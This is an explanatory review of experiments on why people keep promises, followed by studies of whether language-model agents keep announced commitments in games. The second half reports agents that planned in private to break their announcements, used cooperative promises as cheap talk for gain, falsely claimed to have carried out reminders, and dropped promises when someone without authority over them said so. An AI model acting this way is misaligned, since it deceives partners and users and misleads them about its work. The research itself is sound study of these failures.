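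Someone who says "I'll probably cooperate" is making a prediction. If he then defects, he was mistaken, but he hasn't broken his word. "I'm planning to cooperate" states an intention, which the speaker is free to change. A speaker who says "I promise to cooperate" gives up that freedom. The listener now has a claim on him, and only the listener can release him from it. A threat, such as "if you defect, I'll defect from then on", also announces a future action, but the listener has no claim to it and would prefer that the speaker not carry it out.

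Experimenters rarely separate promises from statements of intent. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), which most later work responds to, counted "I'm going to choose roll" as a promise. Most of the evidence is therefore about people who told a partner what they would do, whether or not they explicitly promised to do it.

### Three explanations

One explanation is guilt aversion, a dislike of giving a partner less than one believes the partner expected. On this account, promisors know that a promise raises their partner's expectations, and they keep it to avoid disappointing the partner. A simpler explanation is commitment to one's word, a preference for doing what one promised, whatever the partner expects.

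The remaining explanation is that people follow social norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm if they believe that others both follow it and think people should follow it. A conversation can bring such a norm to mind, such as the norm of keeping promises. *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) cites related work in which people feel worse when they do something that others would judge inappropriate.

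These accounts make different predictions when someone makes a promise that the other person doesn't expect them to keep, or when the other person expects something that was never promised. Suppose you promise to help a friend move house, then learn that she has stopped counting on you because someone told her you are unreliable. Guilt aversion now gives you less reason to turn up, but commitment gives you as much as before. Now suppose you promised nothing, but your brother told her you would come, and she is counting on it. Guilt aversion gives you a reason to go, but commitment does not.

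| Account | The partner expects more, the promise is the same | The partner expects the same, but the player made no promise to that partner |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt aversion | more cooperation | no change |
| Commitment to one's word | no change | less cooperation |
| Social norm | no change, unless people also think that more is owed | less cooperation if the norm is about promises, no change if talk has brought to mind a broader norm such as fairness |

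The norm account is the hardest to test, because its predictions depend on which norm people have in mind. The accounts can all be partly true, since people may dislike both disappointing others and breaking their word.

### The guilt formula and a trust game

Charness and Dufwenberg paired students in Santa Barbara for a game they played once. One player, the recipient, could opt out, which gave both players $5, or opt in. The other player, the decider, could then keep the money or share it. Keeping it paid the decider $14 and the recipient nothing. Sharing it paid the decider $10, and the recipient got $12 unless a die came up 1, in which case he got nothing. Sharing was therefore worth $12 × 5/6 = $10 to the recipient on average. A recipient who got nothing couldn't tell whether the decider had kept the money or the die had come up 1, so deciders could keep the money without being found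 out.

Let $t$ be the chance of sharing that the recipient has in mind, as the decider sees it. The decider then believes that the recipient expects $10t$ dollars. If the decider keeps the money, the recipient gets nothing and is $10t$ dollars short of what he expected. Let $g$ be the weight that the decider puts on this disappointment. Keeping the money is worth $14 - 10gt$ to him, and sharing is worth 10, so sharing is better if

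$$14 - 10gt < 10, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad gt > 0.4.$$

A decider with $g = 0.3$ keeps the money even if he knows the recipient is certain he will share. A decider with $g = 0.7$ shares if $t$ is above 0.57, so a promise that raises $t$ from 0.5 to 0.7 changes his choice. If the recipient thinks the promise will have this effect, he has a reason to believe it, and his belief makes the decider more likely to keep his promise.

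Suppose your partner cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. If he thinks you will cooperate with probability $t$, he expects $30t$ points. Under guilt aversion, the formula gives $30gt$ for $k$, the inner penalty for defecting on him. With $g = 1$ and $t = 0.8$, $k$ is 24. So $k$ rises and falls with what the partner expects. Under the commitment account, a promise instead adds the same amount to $k$ whatever the value of $t$.

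In some sessions, the decider could first write the recipient a message in his own words, and in others the recipient could write to the decider. In two versions, opting out paid $7 instead of $5, which made trusting less attractive.

| Payment for opting out | Messages | Recipients who opted in | Deciders who shared | Pairs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | none | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | from the decider | 74% | 67% | 50% |
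| $5 | from the recipient | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | none | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | from the decider | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from deciders raised sharing by more than 20 percentage points at both payoff levels, while messages from recipients made no significant difference. Of the deciders who made a promise, 79 percent shared, compared with 33 percent of those who could have made one but didn't.

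Charness and Dufwenberg also paid players for accurate guesses about each other's beliefs. In the $5 version, deciders' average estimate of $t$ rose from 46 to 64 percent when they could send messages. By the formula, this lowers the minimum guilt weight at which a decider shares from 0.87 to 0.63. In all five versions, deciders who shared gave higher estimates of recipients' expectations than deciders who kept the money.

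### Why the first experiment could not settle the question

Guilt aversion predicts this link between beliefs and choices, but the choices could also cause the beliefs. A decider who has already chosen to share may assume that most people would do the same and that recipients know it. His high estimate of $t$ would then result from his choice.

The difference in beliefs is also too small to explain most of the difference in sharing. Deciders who had made a promise put $t$ only 8 points higher than those who hadn't, but their rate of sharing was 46 points higher. In Charness and Dufwenberg's regression, a difference of 8 points in beliefs goes with a difference of at most about 9 points in sharing. The rest must arise either because promises matter in themselves or because the people who make them are more generous to begin with.

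Charness and Dufwenberg argued against a fixed cost of lying as the reason people keep promises. They compared deciders who could send messages with deciders who could only receive them, and found no significant difference in sharing once they held beliefs constant. But the estimates are very imprecise. For a decider who puts $t$ at 60 percent, they are consistent with a gap of up to about 21 points in the direction a cost of lying would produce.

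Poker is a better argument for Charness and Dufwenberg's view. Players bluff without feeling guilty because, they argue, nobody at the table expects the truth. But social norms can explain this equally well, since everyone accepts that the norm of honesty doesn't apply in poker.

Their argument against reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness, is more convincing. A recipient who believes a promise opts in because he expects to gain, so his trust is less of a favour than it would be without the promise. A decider who only wanted to repay favours would therefore have less reason to share after promising.

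Another possibility is that deciders behaved well because they thought the experimenters might be watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this with a double-blind procedure, which hid each person's choices from the experimenters as well. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

The wording of promises matters more. In a follow-up experiment, *Bare promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2010) gave deciders a ready-made promise to send instead of letting them write their own. The ready-made promise had only a small effect, and the experiment gave only limited support to either a dislike of lying or guilt aversion. If people disliked lying in itself, a ready-made promise should bind them about as well as one they wrote themselves. Guilt aversion can explain the weak effect if recipients don't take ready-made promises seriously, because $t$ then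 hardly rises. The promise option at Brown was also ready-made, and it too had little effect unless players could punish each other.

### Changing partners after the promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated a promise from the expectation it creates. Students in Jena chatted in pairs before they knew which of them would be the decider. The computer then chose the deciders and gave half of them a new recipient from another pair. Deciders with a new recipient knew about the change and could read the recipient's earlier chat, which they did in 96 percent of cases. Recipients never learned whether their partner had changed.

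A recipient who had received a promise therefore had the same expectations whether he faced the person who made it or someone else. Under guilt aversion, the decider should treat him the same in both cases, while under the commitment account, only the decider's own promise to that recipient should matter. The payoffs for keeping and sharing were the same as in Santa Barbara, but in euros, and recipients couldn't opt out.

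Deciders who had promised to share did so 73 percent of the time when they kept the same partner, and 54 percent of the time when they got a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Their estimates of what recipients expected hardly differed, at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharing was more common with the original partner in all six sessions. Because the computer changed partners at random, the difference can't be the result of generous people making more promises.

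The reverse comparison also counts against guilt aversion. When no one had promised the new partner anything, deciders' estimate of the partner's expectations fell to 0.62, but the sharing rate stayed almost the same, at 52 percent.

Deciders who had made no promise shared about as often with their old partner (52 percent) as with a new one (54 to 56 percent). This suggests that liking the person they had chatted with doesn't explain why deciders kept their promises. It is only a rough check, because the groups are small and people choose for themselves whether to promise.

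Vanberg's experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people keep promises only because they care about what others expect, no matter who created the expectation. But people might care only about expectations they created themselves. Vanberg couldn't test this because he changed expectations through other people's promises.

### Changing expectations while keeping the promise

In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) tested why people keep promises, using 280 students in Los Angeles. A decider could write to a recipient, who then opted in or out. The decider could give the recipient up to $12, but only if a random device allowed it, and gave up $1 for every $3 the recipient received.

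The device was either reliable, with a 5/6 chance of allowing a gift, or unreliable, with a 1/6 chance. Both players learned which one they had only after the decider had written her message and the recipient had opted in. A recipient who was sure the decider would give the full $12 could expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. The decider chose how much to give if a gift turned out to be possible. Her promise and her ability to keep it were the same in both cases, so only the recipient's expectations differed.

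Deciders who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one (p < 0.01). The difference wasn't significant among those who had written something else or nothing. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that guilt aversion is conditional, meaning people care about a partner's expectations if their own promise supports them. This fits Vanberg's result, because a decider in Jena with a new partner hadn't raised that partner's hopes.

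The experiment shows that expectations can affect promise-keeping, but the effect is small. The most a recipient could expect differed fivefold between the two devices, but gifts differed by 9 percent. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that just under half of their subjects had no guilt aversion. Each decider chose for both devices, which may have encouraged some to give two different answers, but they report similar results from a study with separate groups for the two devices.

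The evidence that guilt requires a promise is weaker. In a regression, the effect of the device was significantly larger after a promise than after no message (p = 0.04), but not significantly larger than after other messages (p = 0.12). People also chose whether to promise, so those who did may already have been more prone to guilt.

### Two experiments in Rome

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues varied promises and expectations in the same experiment. They used Vanberg's game but set the chance that the computer would change a decider's partner at either 25 or 75 percent, and players learned which after chatting. Recipients trusted a promise more if they would probably still be paired with the person who made it. Deciders who had made a promise anticipated this and estimated recipients' expectations at 0.80 when a change was unlikely and 0.66 when it was likely.

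If guilt explains why people keep their own promises, deciders who kept their partner should have shared more often when expectations were high. They shared 51 percent of the time when expectations were high and 58 percent when expectations were low. The difference isn't significant, but it is the opposite of what guilt aversion predicts. By the formula, only deciders with a guilt weight between about 0.5 and 0.6 should have changed their choice, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The finding is notable partly because one of the researchers, Martin Dufwenberg, had helped develop the guilt account.

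The commitment explanation did better, but only when a change was likely. In that case, deciders kept their own promises 58 percent of the time and honoured someone else's 28 percent of the time. When a change was unlikely, the figures were 51 and 47 percent, which is not a significant difference.

*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) then applied Vanberg's method to the original trust game, where only the decider can send a message. The table covers all the experiments that changed partners, and shows how often deciders shared if they had made a promise to their first partner.

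| Experiment | Same partner | New partner, promised by someone else | New partner, no promise from anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg, Jena | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018, change unlikely | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018, change likely | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2021 | 74% | 70% | 59% |

The 2021 result is the opposite of Vanberg's and matches what guilt aversion predicts, not what commitment predicts. Deciders honoured a stranger's promise almost as often as their own, and they shared significantly less if the recipient had received no promise. Sharing also followed their estimates of the recipient's expectations, which were 70, 67 and 54 percent in the three situations.

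Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two games involve different kinds of promise. In the Jena game, either player could turn out to be the decider, so each could promise to share. If both did, they had an informal agreement, and people may want to honour agreements whatever the other side expects. In the trust game, only one player makes a promise, so his partner's expectations may matter more.

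The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the country where they were run. The explanation also doesn't account for the 2018 results, because players could exchange promises in that experiment too, but commitment had no clear effect when a change of partner was unlikely.

In a social dilemma, each player can exploit the other, so an exchange of promises is more like the chats in Jena than the one-way messages in the trust game. Commitment is therefore the better guess for why people keep promises in dilemmas. But none of these experiments used a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, and in all of them only one player made the final choice between keeping the money and sharing it.

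### Do promises change people or only sort them?

Promises might predict sharing without causing it if the people who make them would have shared anyway. In the 2021 experiment, some deciders were paired with a new partner who had received no promise. Those who had earlier made a promise shared 59 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who had not. The two groups had almost the same beliefs about what the new partner expected, and neither had promised that partner anything. People who make promises therefore seem more willing to share in general.

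Ismayilov and Potters ran an experiment to measure how much of the effect comes from such differences. In an earlier version, *Promises as commitments*, a decider's message had a 50 percent chance of reaching the recipient, and otherwise the experimenters replaced it with an empty sheet. Even when the message didn't arrive, deciders who had written a promise were more likely to share than those who hadn't. This looks like commitment, since the recipient had no promise to rely on.

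But Ismayilov and Potters (2016), in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, added a control group that could write messages but not make promises, and its members shared as much on average as people who could make them. Promises had apparently shown who was trustworthy without making anyone more so. That can't fully explain why people keep promises, because in Jena, among similar people who had all made promises, those paired with the partner they had promised shared more than those paired with a new one.

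People's reluctance to make false promises also helps to distinguish cooperators from defectors. In *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap* (2021), Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli told each player privately which of two sets of payoffs he had. Some players always earned more by defecting, while the others wanted to cooperate if their partner did. Before choosing, either player could send the free message "I will play H", which meant cooperation. A defector who used it to trick a partner into cooperating would earn 24 points instead of 20, a gain worth 16 euro cents.

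About half of the defectors didn't send the message, so a promise was some evidence that the sender meant to cooperate. Players who wanted to cooperate earned 30.8 points on average, compared with 21.7 without messages. Standard theory predicts at most 30, since it assumes that every defector would lie. The stakes were tiny, though, so the result doesn't show how many people would refuse to lie for a larger gain.

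An older experiment tested whether discussion raises cooperation through commitment or through group identity, the tendency to see oneself and the others as one group. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) let some groups discuss a social dilemma and varied how much a person's cooperation would help to provide the common good. Discussion should help less when cooperating does the group little good if it works by making people care about the group, but just as much if it works because people want to keep their word. Discussion raised cooperation to a similar degree whether or not cooperating was effective, which favours commitment.

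### What a player needs in order to keep promises

The accounts require different things of a player, so a language-model agent could meet the conditions for one and not for another.

If a player has lost all record of his promise, commitment to his word can't affect his choice, but guilt aversion still can if he knows what his partner expects. People remember promises well enough for them to affect choices some time later. In *Trust and Promises over Time*, Ederer and Schneider found that communication, mostly through promises, raised trust and cooperation by about 50 percent, even when three weeks passed between the message and the choice.

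Commitment also requires a player to treat the promise as his own. Vanberg's deciders could read a stranger's promise on the screen, but it didn't affect their choices. Conditional guilt aversion has the same requirement, because it applies only to expectations that a player's own promise supports. Simple guilt aversion doesn't, and the deciders in the 2021 experiment behaved as it predicts.

A guilt-averse player has to estimate what his partner thinks he will do, which is different from predicting what the partner will do. He also has to update this estimate when a promise changes the partner's expectation. A player who is committed to keeping his word doesn't need this estimate. A player who follows a norm needs to know what other people think he ought to do.

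Finally, a player has to have a reason to keep a promise even if nobody would find out he broke it, because a player who only fears punishment will break his promises when he is sure he can get away with it. In the trust game, people still kept promises when the die hid selfish choices from recipients, and when the double-blind version also hid them from the experimenters. The reason also has to outweigh the gain from breaking the promise, which was $4 in the trust game.

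## Whether language-model agents keep promises

People in one-shot games often give up money to keep a promise, but language-model agents instructed to maximise their payoff break most announcements that they would gain by breaking, including ones they wrote themselves. In a longer game where a betrayed partner could retaliate, they kept agreements about as often as people did.

### Nine models with assigned announcements

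Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games. The prompt gave an agent the rules, the action it had "publicly announced" and the actions that the two to four other players had announced. The agent then chose what to do. The other players existed only in the prompt, and the researchers had assigned every announcement, including the agent's own. They asked each model five times about each situation and counted its most common answer. The games were:

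- a public goods game, where each player has 5 tokens and the group shares 1.5 times whatever its members contribute;
- the diner's dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap dish (worth 5, costing 2) or an expensive one (worth 10, costing 8);
- the weakest-link game, where each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own;
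- a fishing game, where each player catches up to 5 fish, but nobody gets anything if the total exceeds three fish per player;
- the volunteer's dilemma, where volunteers earn nothing, and the others earn 1 if somebody volunteers and lose 5 if nobody does;
- the El Farol bar game, where going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and costs 5 otherwise.

Of the six games, only the public goods game and the diner's dilemma are social dilemmas. In the other four, a player's best choice depends on what the other players do.

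On average, the agents departed from their announcement in 56.6 percent of situations, and group size made almost no difference. Qwen3-30B did so least often (29 percent) and Gemini 3 Flash most often (68 percent). The researchers sorted the deviations by who would gain if everyone else acted as announced:

| Type of deviation | Agent's payoff | Group's result | How often agents took the opportunity |
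|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | higher | no worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | higher | worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | no higher | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | no higher | no better | 19.3% |

### What the deviation rate counts

Many of these deviations wouldn't bother a partner. In one fishing situation, the agent has announced 2 fish and two others have announced 4 each. If everyone keeps to that, the total is 10, which is one above the limit, and nobody gets anything. If the agent takes only 1 fish, all three players keep their catch, but the researchers count this as a lie.

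The weakest-link game has the same problem. A player does best by matching the lowest effort that the others have announced, and doing so never hurts the group. An agent that always does this deviates from its assigned number five times out of six, or 83 percent of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash deviated at exactly that rate.

Other deviations helped nobody. In the fishing game, agents sometimes caught so much that the total went over the limit and they lost their own catch as well. These deviations look more like arithmetic mistakes than attempts to cheat.

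Even in the diner's dilemma, agents that break their announcements equally often can behave in opposite ways. In groups of three, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 both broke exactly half of their announcements. GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish, even after announcing the cheap one, while DeepSeek always ordered the cheap dish, even after announcing the expensive one.

For promise-keeping, the relevant question is how often an agent broke an announcement to cooperate. The rates that Shi and colleagues give for each game imply the following answers for the two social dilemmas:

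| Model | Contributed less than announced | Ordered the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 33% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 42% |
| Average | 66% | 77% |

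The figures for the diner's dilemma rest on only 12 situations per model, but both averages are well above the 38.4 percent for selfish deviations across all games. The overall rate is lower because it includes games in which agents could also gain without hurting anyone, and they usually did that instead.

Qwen3-30B, the apparent exception, contributed exactly what it had announced every time, but it may have just repeated the number in the prompt. In the weakest-link game, it also stuck to its announced effort at least 94 percent of the time, even though changing it would usually have helped the agent and hurt nobody.

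In the public goods game, an agent in a group of three gains half a token by withholding one it had announced it would contribute. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, the strictest payoff-maximisers, did this even when they had announced only one token. Any reluctance they had to break an announcement was therefore too weak to outweigh a gain of half a token. Most of Vanberg's students, in contrast, gave up 4 euros to keep a promise to their original partner.

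But the prompt told the agents to maximise their final payout. As with CoopEval, the results can't show whether the models would have kept their word without that instruction.

### Whose promise was it?

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. If the models had written their own, a model that honestly announced selfish actions would have had few commitments to break, and the comparison would have mixed up what models announce with what they do afterwards. The researchers also argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own.

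That doesn't follow if agents, like the participants in Vanberg's experiment, keep their own promises more often than promises someone else had made. We should then expect agents to follow assigned announcements less often than ones they wrote themselves.

The agents didn't know that the announcements were assigned, though, because the prompt presented the announcements as their own. In one response, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a motive: "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more." The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent treats an assigned announcement as a commitment it made or as just another fact about the game.

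The wording was also weaker than a promise. The agents had announced an action, and nobody had asked for their word or claimed to be relying on it. But people in the trust game mostly acted on similar statements of intent.

### What agents write when they deviate

The researchers had GPT-5.1 classify the explanations that agents gave for 20,428 deviations from their announcements. In half of the explanations, the agent didn't mention its announcement. In another 4 percent, it mentioned the announcement but didn't acknowledge departing from it. In about 30 percent, it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as reconsidering. In the remaining 16 percent, it either openly described the change as lying or breaking a promise or reasoned strategically about the announcement.

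Shi and colleagues conclude that agents mostly break promises because they optimise payoffs without reflection, rather than because they intend to deceive. This is plausible for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which left out the announcement in more than 80 percent of cases. Qwen3-30B was the only other model to leave it out in a majority of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an explicit or strategic explanation in 34 percent of cases, and Qwen3-235B did so in 40 percent.

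The agents were asked only for "brief reasoning", and some companies filter their models' reasoning before users see it. An agent whose two-sentence explanation doesn't mention its announcement may still have taken the announcement into account.

### Announcements that agents write themselves

A later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let agents write their own announcements. It used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in the same six games, with five agents per group and ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced their actions one after another, and then chose in private. Afterwards, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

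These are the shares of announcements that agents broke in groups made up of a single model:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Fishing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| El Farol bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Weakest link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. The paper gives a range of 0 to 98.6 percent for "the same model", but the 0 is Claude's figure and the 98.6 is Llama's. Claude did span the full range in the opening round, keeping every announcement in the weakest-link game and breaking every one in the diner's dilemma and the public goods game.

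The opening round is the closest these experiments come to a one-shot game with self-written announcements. In that round, the three models broke 89 to 100 percent of their announcements in the two social dilemmas. This supports the researchers' earlier guess that models would break their own announcements too.

Comparing the two experiments doesn't measure the effect of authorship, because the models and prompts also differed. The later prompt had separate questions about what the agents planned to do and what they planned to say, and it described the final choice as private. Both details may have suggested to the agents that their actions could differ from their messages. The agents also had the same instruction to maximise their payout.

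When agents deviated from what they had announced, they had usually planned to. In the single-model groups, about 79 percent of the deviations were already in the agent's private plan. In the two social dilemmas, the share was above 90 percent for each model. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, at 4.5 percent, because it mostly changed its plan after receiving the others' announcements.

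This seems to contradict the earlier finding that agents rarely mention what they are doing, but the difference probably comes from what the agents were asked. An agent that must write down both its intended action and its intended announcement will reveal any mismatch between them, while an agent that only has to justify its action need not mention the announcement.

### More honest without being more cooperative

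In the diner's dilemma, too, an agent that breaks its announcement may be either defecting or cooperating. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2.00 per round, the payoff from mutual defection. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Each earned 2.99 per round, almost the full payoff from mutual cooperation.

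Claude became much more honest in this game, breaking 100 percent of its announcements in the first round and 6 percent in the second. It kept ordering the expensive dish but started announcing that it would, and its earnings stayed at 2.00.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in the public goods game. By the last round it broke only 5 percent of its announcements, but its earnings imply that it contributed almost nothing. More encouragingly, Claude's broken announcements fell from 100 to 8 percent over the ten rounds, while its average contribution rose from zero to about 2 of its 5 tokens.

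Claude's agents may have used announcements to build cooperation, but no group played without announcements, so repeated play alone could have had the same effect.

### Binding for one model, cheap talk for another

Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group, and Llama did badly in the diner's dilemma. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. Llama did worse when it announced last, after seeing the others' announcements. In groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude, both models earned 2.00.

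The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as binding and the other two models treat them as cheap talk. If so, an agent that trusts announcements will lose money to agents that don't, and a company couldn't safely assume that another company's agent treats "I will cooperate" the same way its own does.

The evidence for this reading is thin. Llama's choices matched the others' announcements only 52 to 59 percent of the time in these groups, and choosing at random between the game's two options would match 50 percent of the time. In groups made up only of Llamas, it broke nearly all its own announcements and gave its partners an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, which does not suggest that it treated announcements as binding. The earnings imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds against Claude and a third against GPT-5.2, down from nearly every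 round among other Llamas. A general tendency to order the cheap dish, which Llama only partly gave up when others exploited it, would also explain the losses.

### Agents and people in the same game

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared agents directly with people. Four players, each with a secret objective, fought over territory in a board game based on *Risk*. They could make private deals, such as agreeing not to attack each other, but nothing enforced these deals. Forty students and staff at Berkeley played 82 games, each against three agents. Groups of four agents then played from the same starting positions.

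The agents kept 70.2 percent of their agreements and the people 65.4 percent, which is not a significant difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7 percent, significantly more than the people did. The agents' rate rose from 71 to 77 percent when the researchers prompted an agent to deal with only one opponent, and fell to 62 percent when they encouraged deception.

GPT-5.2, one of the six models in this pool, broke at least 90 percent of its announcements in the opening round of both social dilemmas. Differences between the games probably explain much of the contrast. A player who betrays an ally in the board game may face an attack a few turns later, and a truce can suit both sides for a while. Agents can keep most agreements of this kind without giving anything up to do so.

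### Promising what an agent cannot do

Participants in the human experiments could nearly always keep their promises, because doing so took one choice on a screen. An AI agent may promise something that its software can't do. For example, a chatbot without a scheduling tool can't send a reminder it offered to send tomorrow, because it won't run again until the user writes.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests of this kind, such as sending a reminder or remembering an allergy for the next conversation. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about when they would run. They promised something impossible in 37.2 percent of their replies and claimed to have already done it in another 8.7 percent, for a total failure rate of 45.9 percent. The automatic checker counted too many replies as failures, but the corrected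 rate is still at least 31.5 percent. The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.4 percent of the time and usually said that it couldn't help.

Giving the small models a scheduler reduced the failures to 14.8 percent, though they sometimes promised a reminder and never set it. The researchers also tried three fixes:

- Telling a model without tools what it couldn't do cut its failures from 45.9 to 25.0 percent. The same information made no difference to models that had a scheduler.
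- Strict instructions about when to promise removed most of the failures without tools, but models with a scheduler then declined more requests that they could have carried out.
- Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones removed slightly more failures, with far fewer unnecessary refusals.

The same problem can arise in a repeated dilemma. An agent may sincerely agree to cooperate next week but have no record of this week's conversation when the time comes. If it then defects, its partner will see a broken promise, just as if the agent had broken it deliberately. Better memory would fix this failure, since it has nothing to do with guilt or commitment.

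### Who can cancel a promise

Only the recipient can cancel a promise, so an agent can err by breaking a promise because someone else told it to, or by keeping one the recipient has cancelled.

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested both errors in a simulated company chat. For example, an assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final. Alice or somebody else later cancels, and then the agenda becomes final. When there was no company policy on who may cancel, and the person who had received the promise cancelled it directly, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69 percent of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation but lost track of it a few messages later.

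Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol never made that mistake, but they dropped the promise in 89 and 83 percent of runs when a colleague with no authority over it told them to. They obeyed a manager even more often. Some of this was ordinary forgetting, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31 percent of promises that nobody had cancelled. One of the tasks inflated that 31 percent because its request left out information the agent needed.

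Adding a one-paragraph policy that only the requester or someone they name may cancel a promise made the two larger models much more accurate. Small models also needed a way to keep track of their promises. Wei and colleagues let agents keep a written list of promises and cancellations. When promises had been cancelled by someone entitled to cancel them, Qwen3.5-9B still carried them out in 6 percent of cases with the list, compared with 67 percent without it. But without the policy, agents also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them. With both the policy and the list, GPT-6 Luna handled 83 percent of cases correctly, up from 49 percent with the policy alone.

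False claims that an agent has been released from its promise matter mainly in groups, because in a two-player dilemma only the partner can release it. In a group, a free rider could tell an agent that its contribution is no longer needed. The chat results suggest that some capable models might believe this, although they have more reason to be suspicious in a public goods game than when a colleague messages them at work.

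### The tests that would separate guilt from commitment

None of these experiments can distinguish guilt aversion from commitment to one's word. Doing so would require changing the partner's expectations while keeping the agent's promise the same, as Ederer and Stremitzer did with people, or switching partners after the promise, as Vanberg did. A limited search of research preprints found no such test on current models, and none that measures how much an agent will give up to avoid lying.

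The closest study is *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), which uses a trust game to estimate how much models repay a player who trusts them. Repayment alone doesn't show why a model repays, because generosity, guilt and a norm of fairness would all lead it to do so.

Researchers could easily run partner-switching experiments with agents. They could give two agents transcripts that differ only in whether the agent itself or another agent made the promise. If the agent that made the promise cooperated more, authorship would matter. Researchers could also delete the promise from an agent's context, which they can't do with a person's memory, and tell the agent only what its partner expects.

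### Which conditions for keeping promises agents meet

| What keeping a promise takes | Current agents |
|---|---|
| Being able to do what was promised | Depends on their tools, which a deployment can supply |
| A record of the promise | Unreliable in many models, but a deployment can supply it |
| Knowing whether the promise still stands | Improves with a written list and a clear rule |
| Treating the promise as one's own | Untested |
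| Acting on an estimate of what the partner expects | Untested for promises |
| A reason to keep the promise when breaking it pays | Mostly missing under instructions to maximise payoff, and varies by model |

Capable models follow a specific rule about promises when the prompt states it, but they lack a reason to keep a promise when doing so leaves them worse off. In the one-shot social dilemmas, four of the nine models broke essentially every promise to cooperate. Writing the promise themselves didn't visibly help the newer models in their opening rounds. Agents did better where partners could respond to betrayal.

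The promise mechanism doesn't transfer to one-shot dilemmas between agents instructed to maximise their own payoff. This conclusion is fairly secure for GPT-5 and the models that behaved like it, but less so for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama and DeepSeek, which kept a good share of their announcements despite the instruction. Some of that may reflect a weak commitment to their word, and some may reflect a tendency to cooperate anyway, as with DeepSeek's choice of cheap dishes. Telling the two apart would require a comparison with agents that had announced nothing.

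Whether agents are found to keep their promises also depends on their instructions. Every one-shot test told agents to maximise their payoff, and none told them to value their word, so the tests are little evidence of what training alone has produced. An operator could supply the missing reason to keep promises by instructing its agent to keep them, which would raise $k$ directly. But the partner can't see that instruction, so the promise will reassure the partner only if the partner has some other way to judge which agents mean what they say.

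## Group identity

Talk may also raise cooperation by creating a group identity. After talking for a few minutes, strangers may see themselves as "us" and give weight to the group's interest, so that they give up money for the others even without having promised to.

Group identity is easy to confuse with two other motives. If a football supporter gives a stranger a lift because the stranger is wearing his club's scarf, his motive is group identity. If he does it because they have been chatting at the bus stop, his motive is reduced social distance, meaning the stranger has become less anonymous to him. If he does it because he thinks fellow supporters would do the same for him, he is expecting reciprocity from his own group.

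Experiments in which players see each other without talking mainly test the effects of social distance, and their results differ. In 1999, Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey reported that players who had looked at each other in silence treated each other better than anonymous players did. Brosig and Weimann found no such effect in their public goods game.

### What a weight on the partner's payoff does

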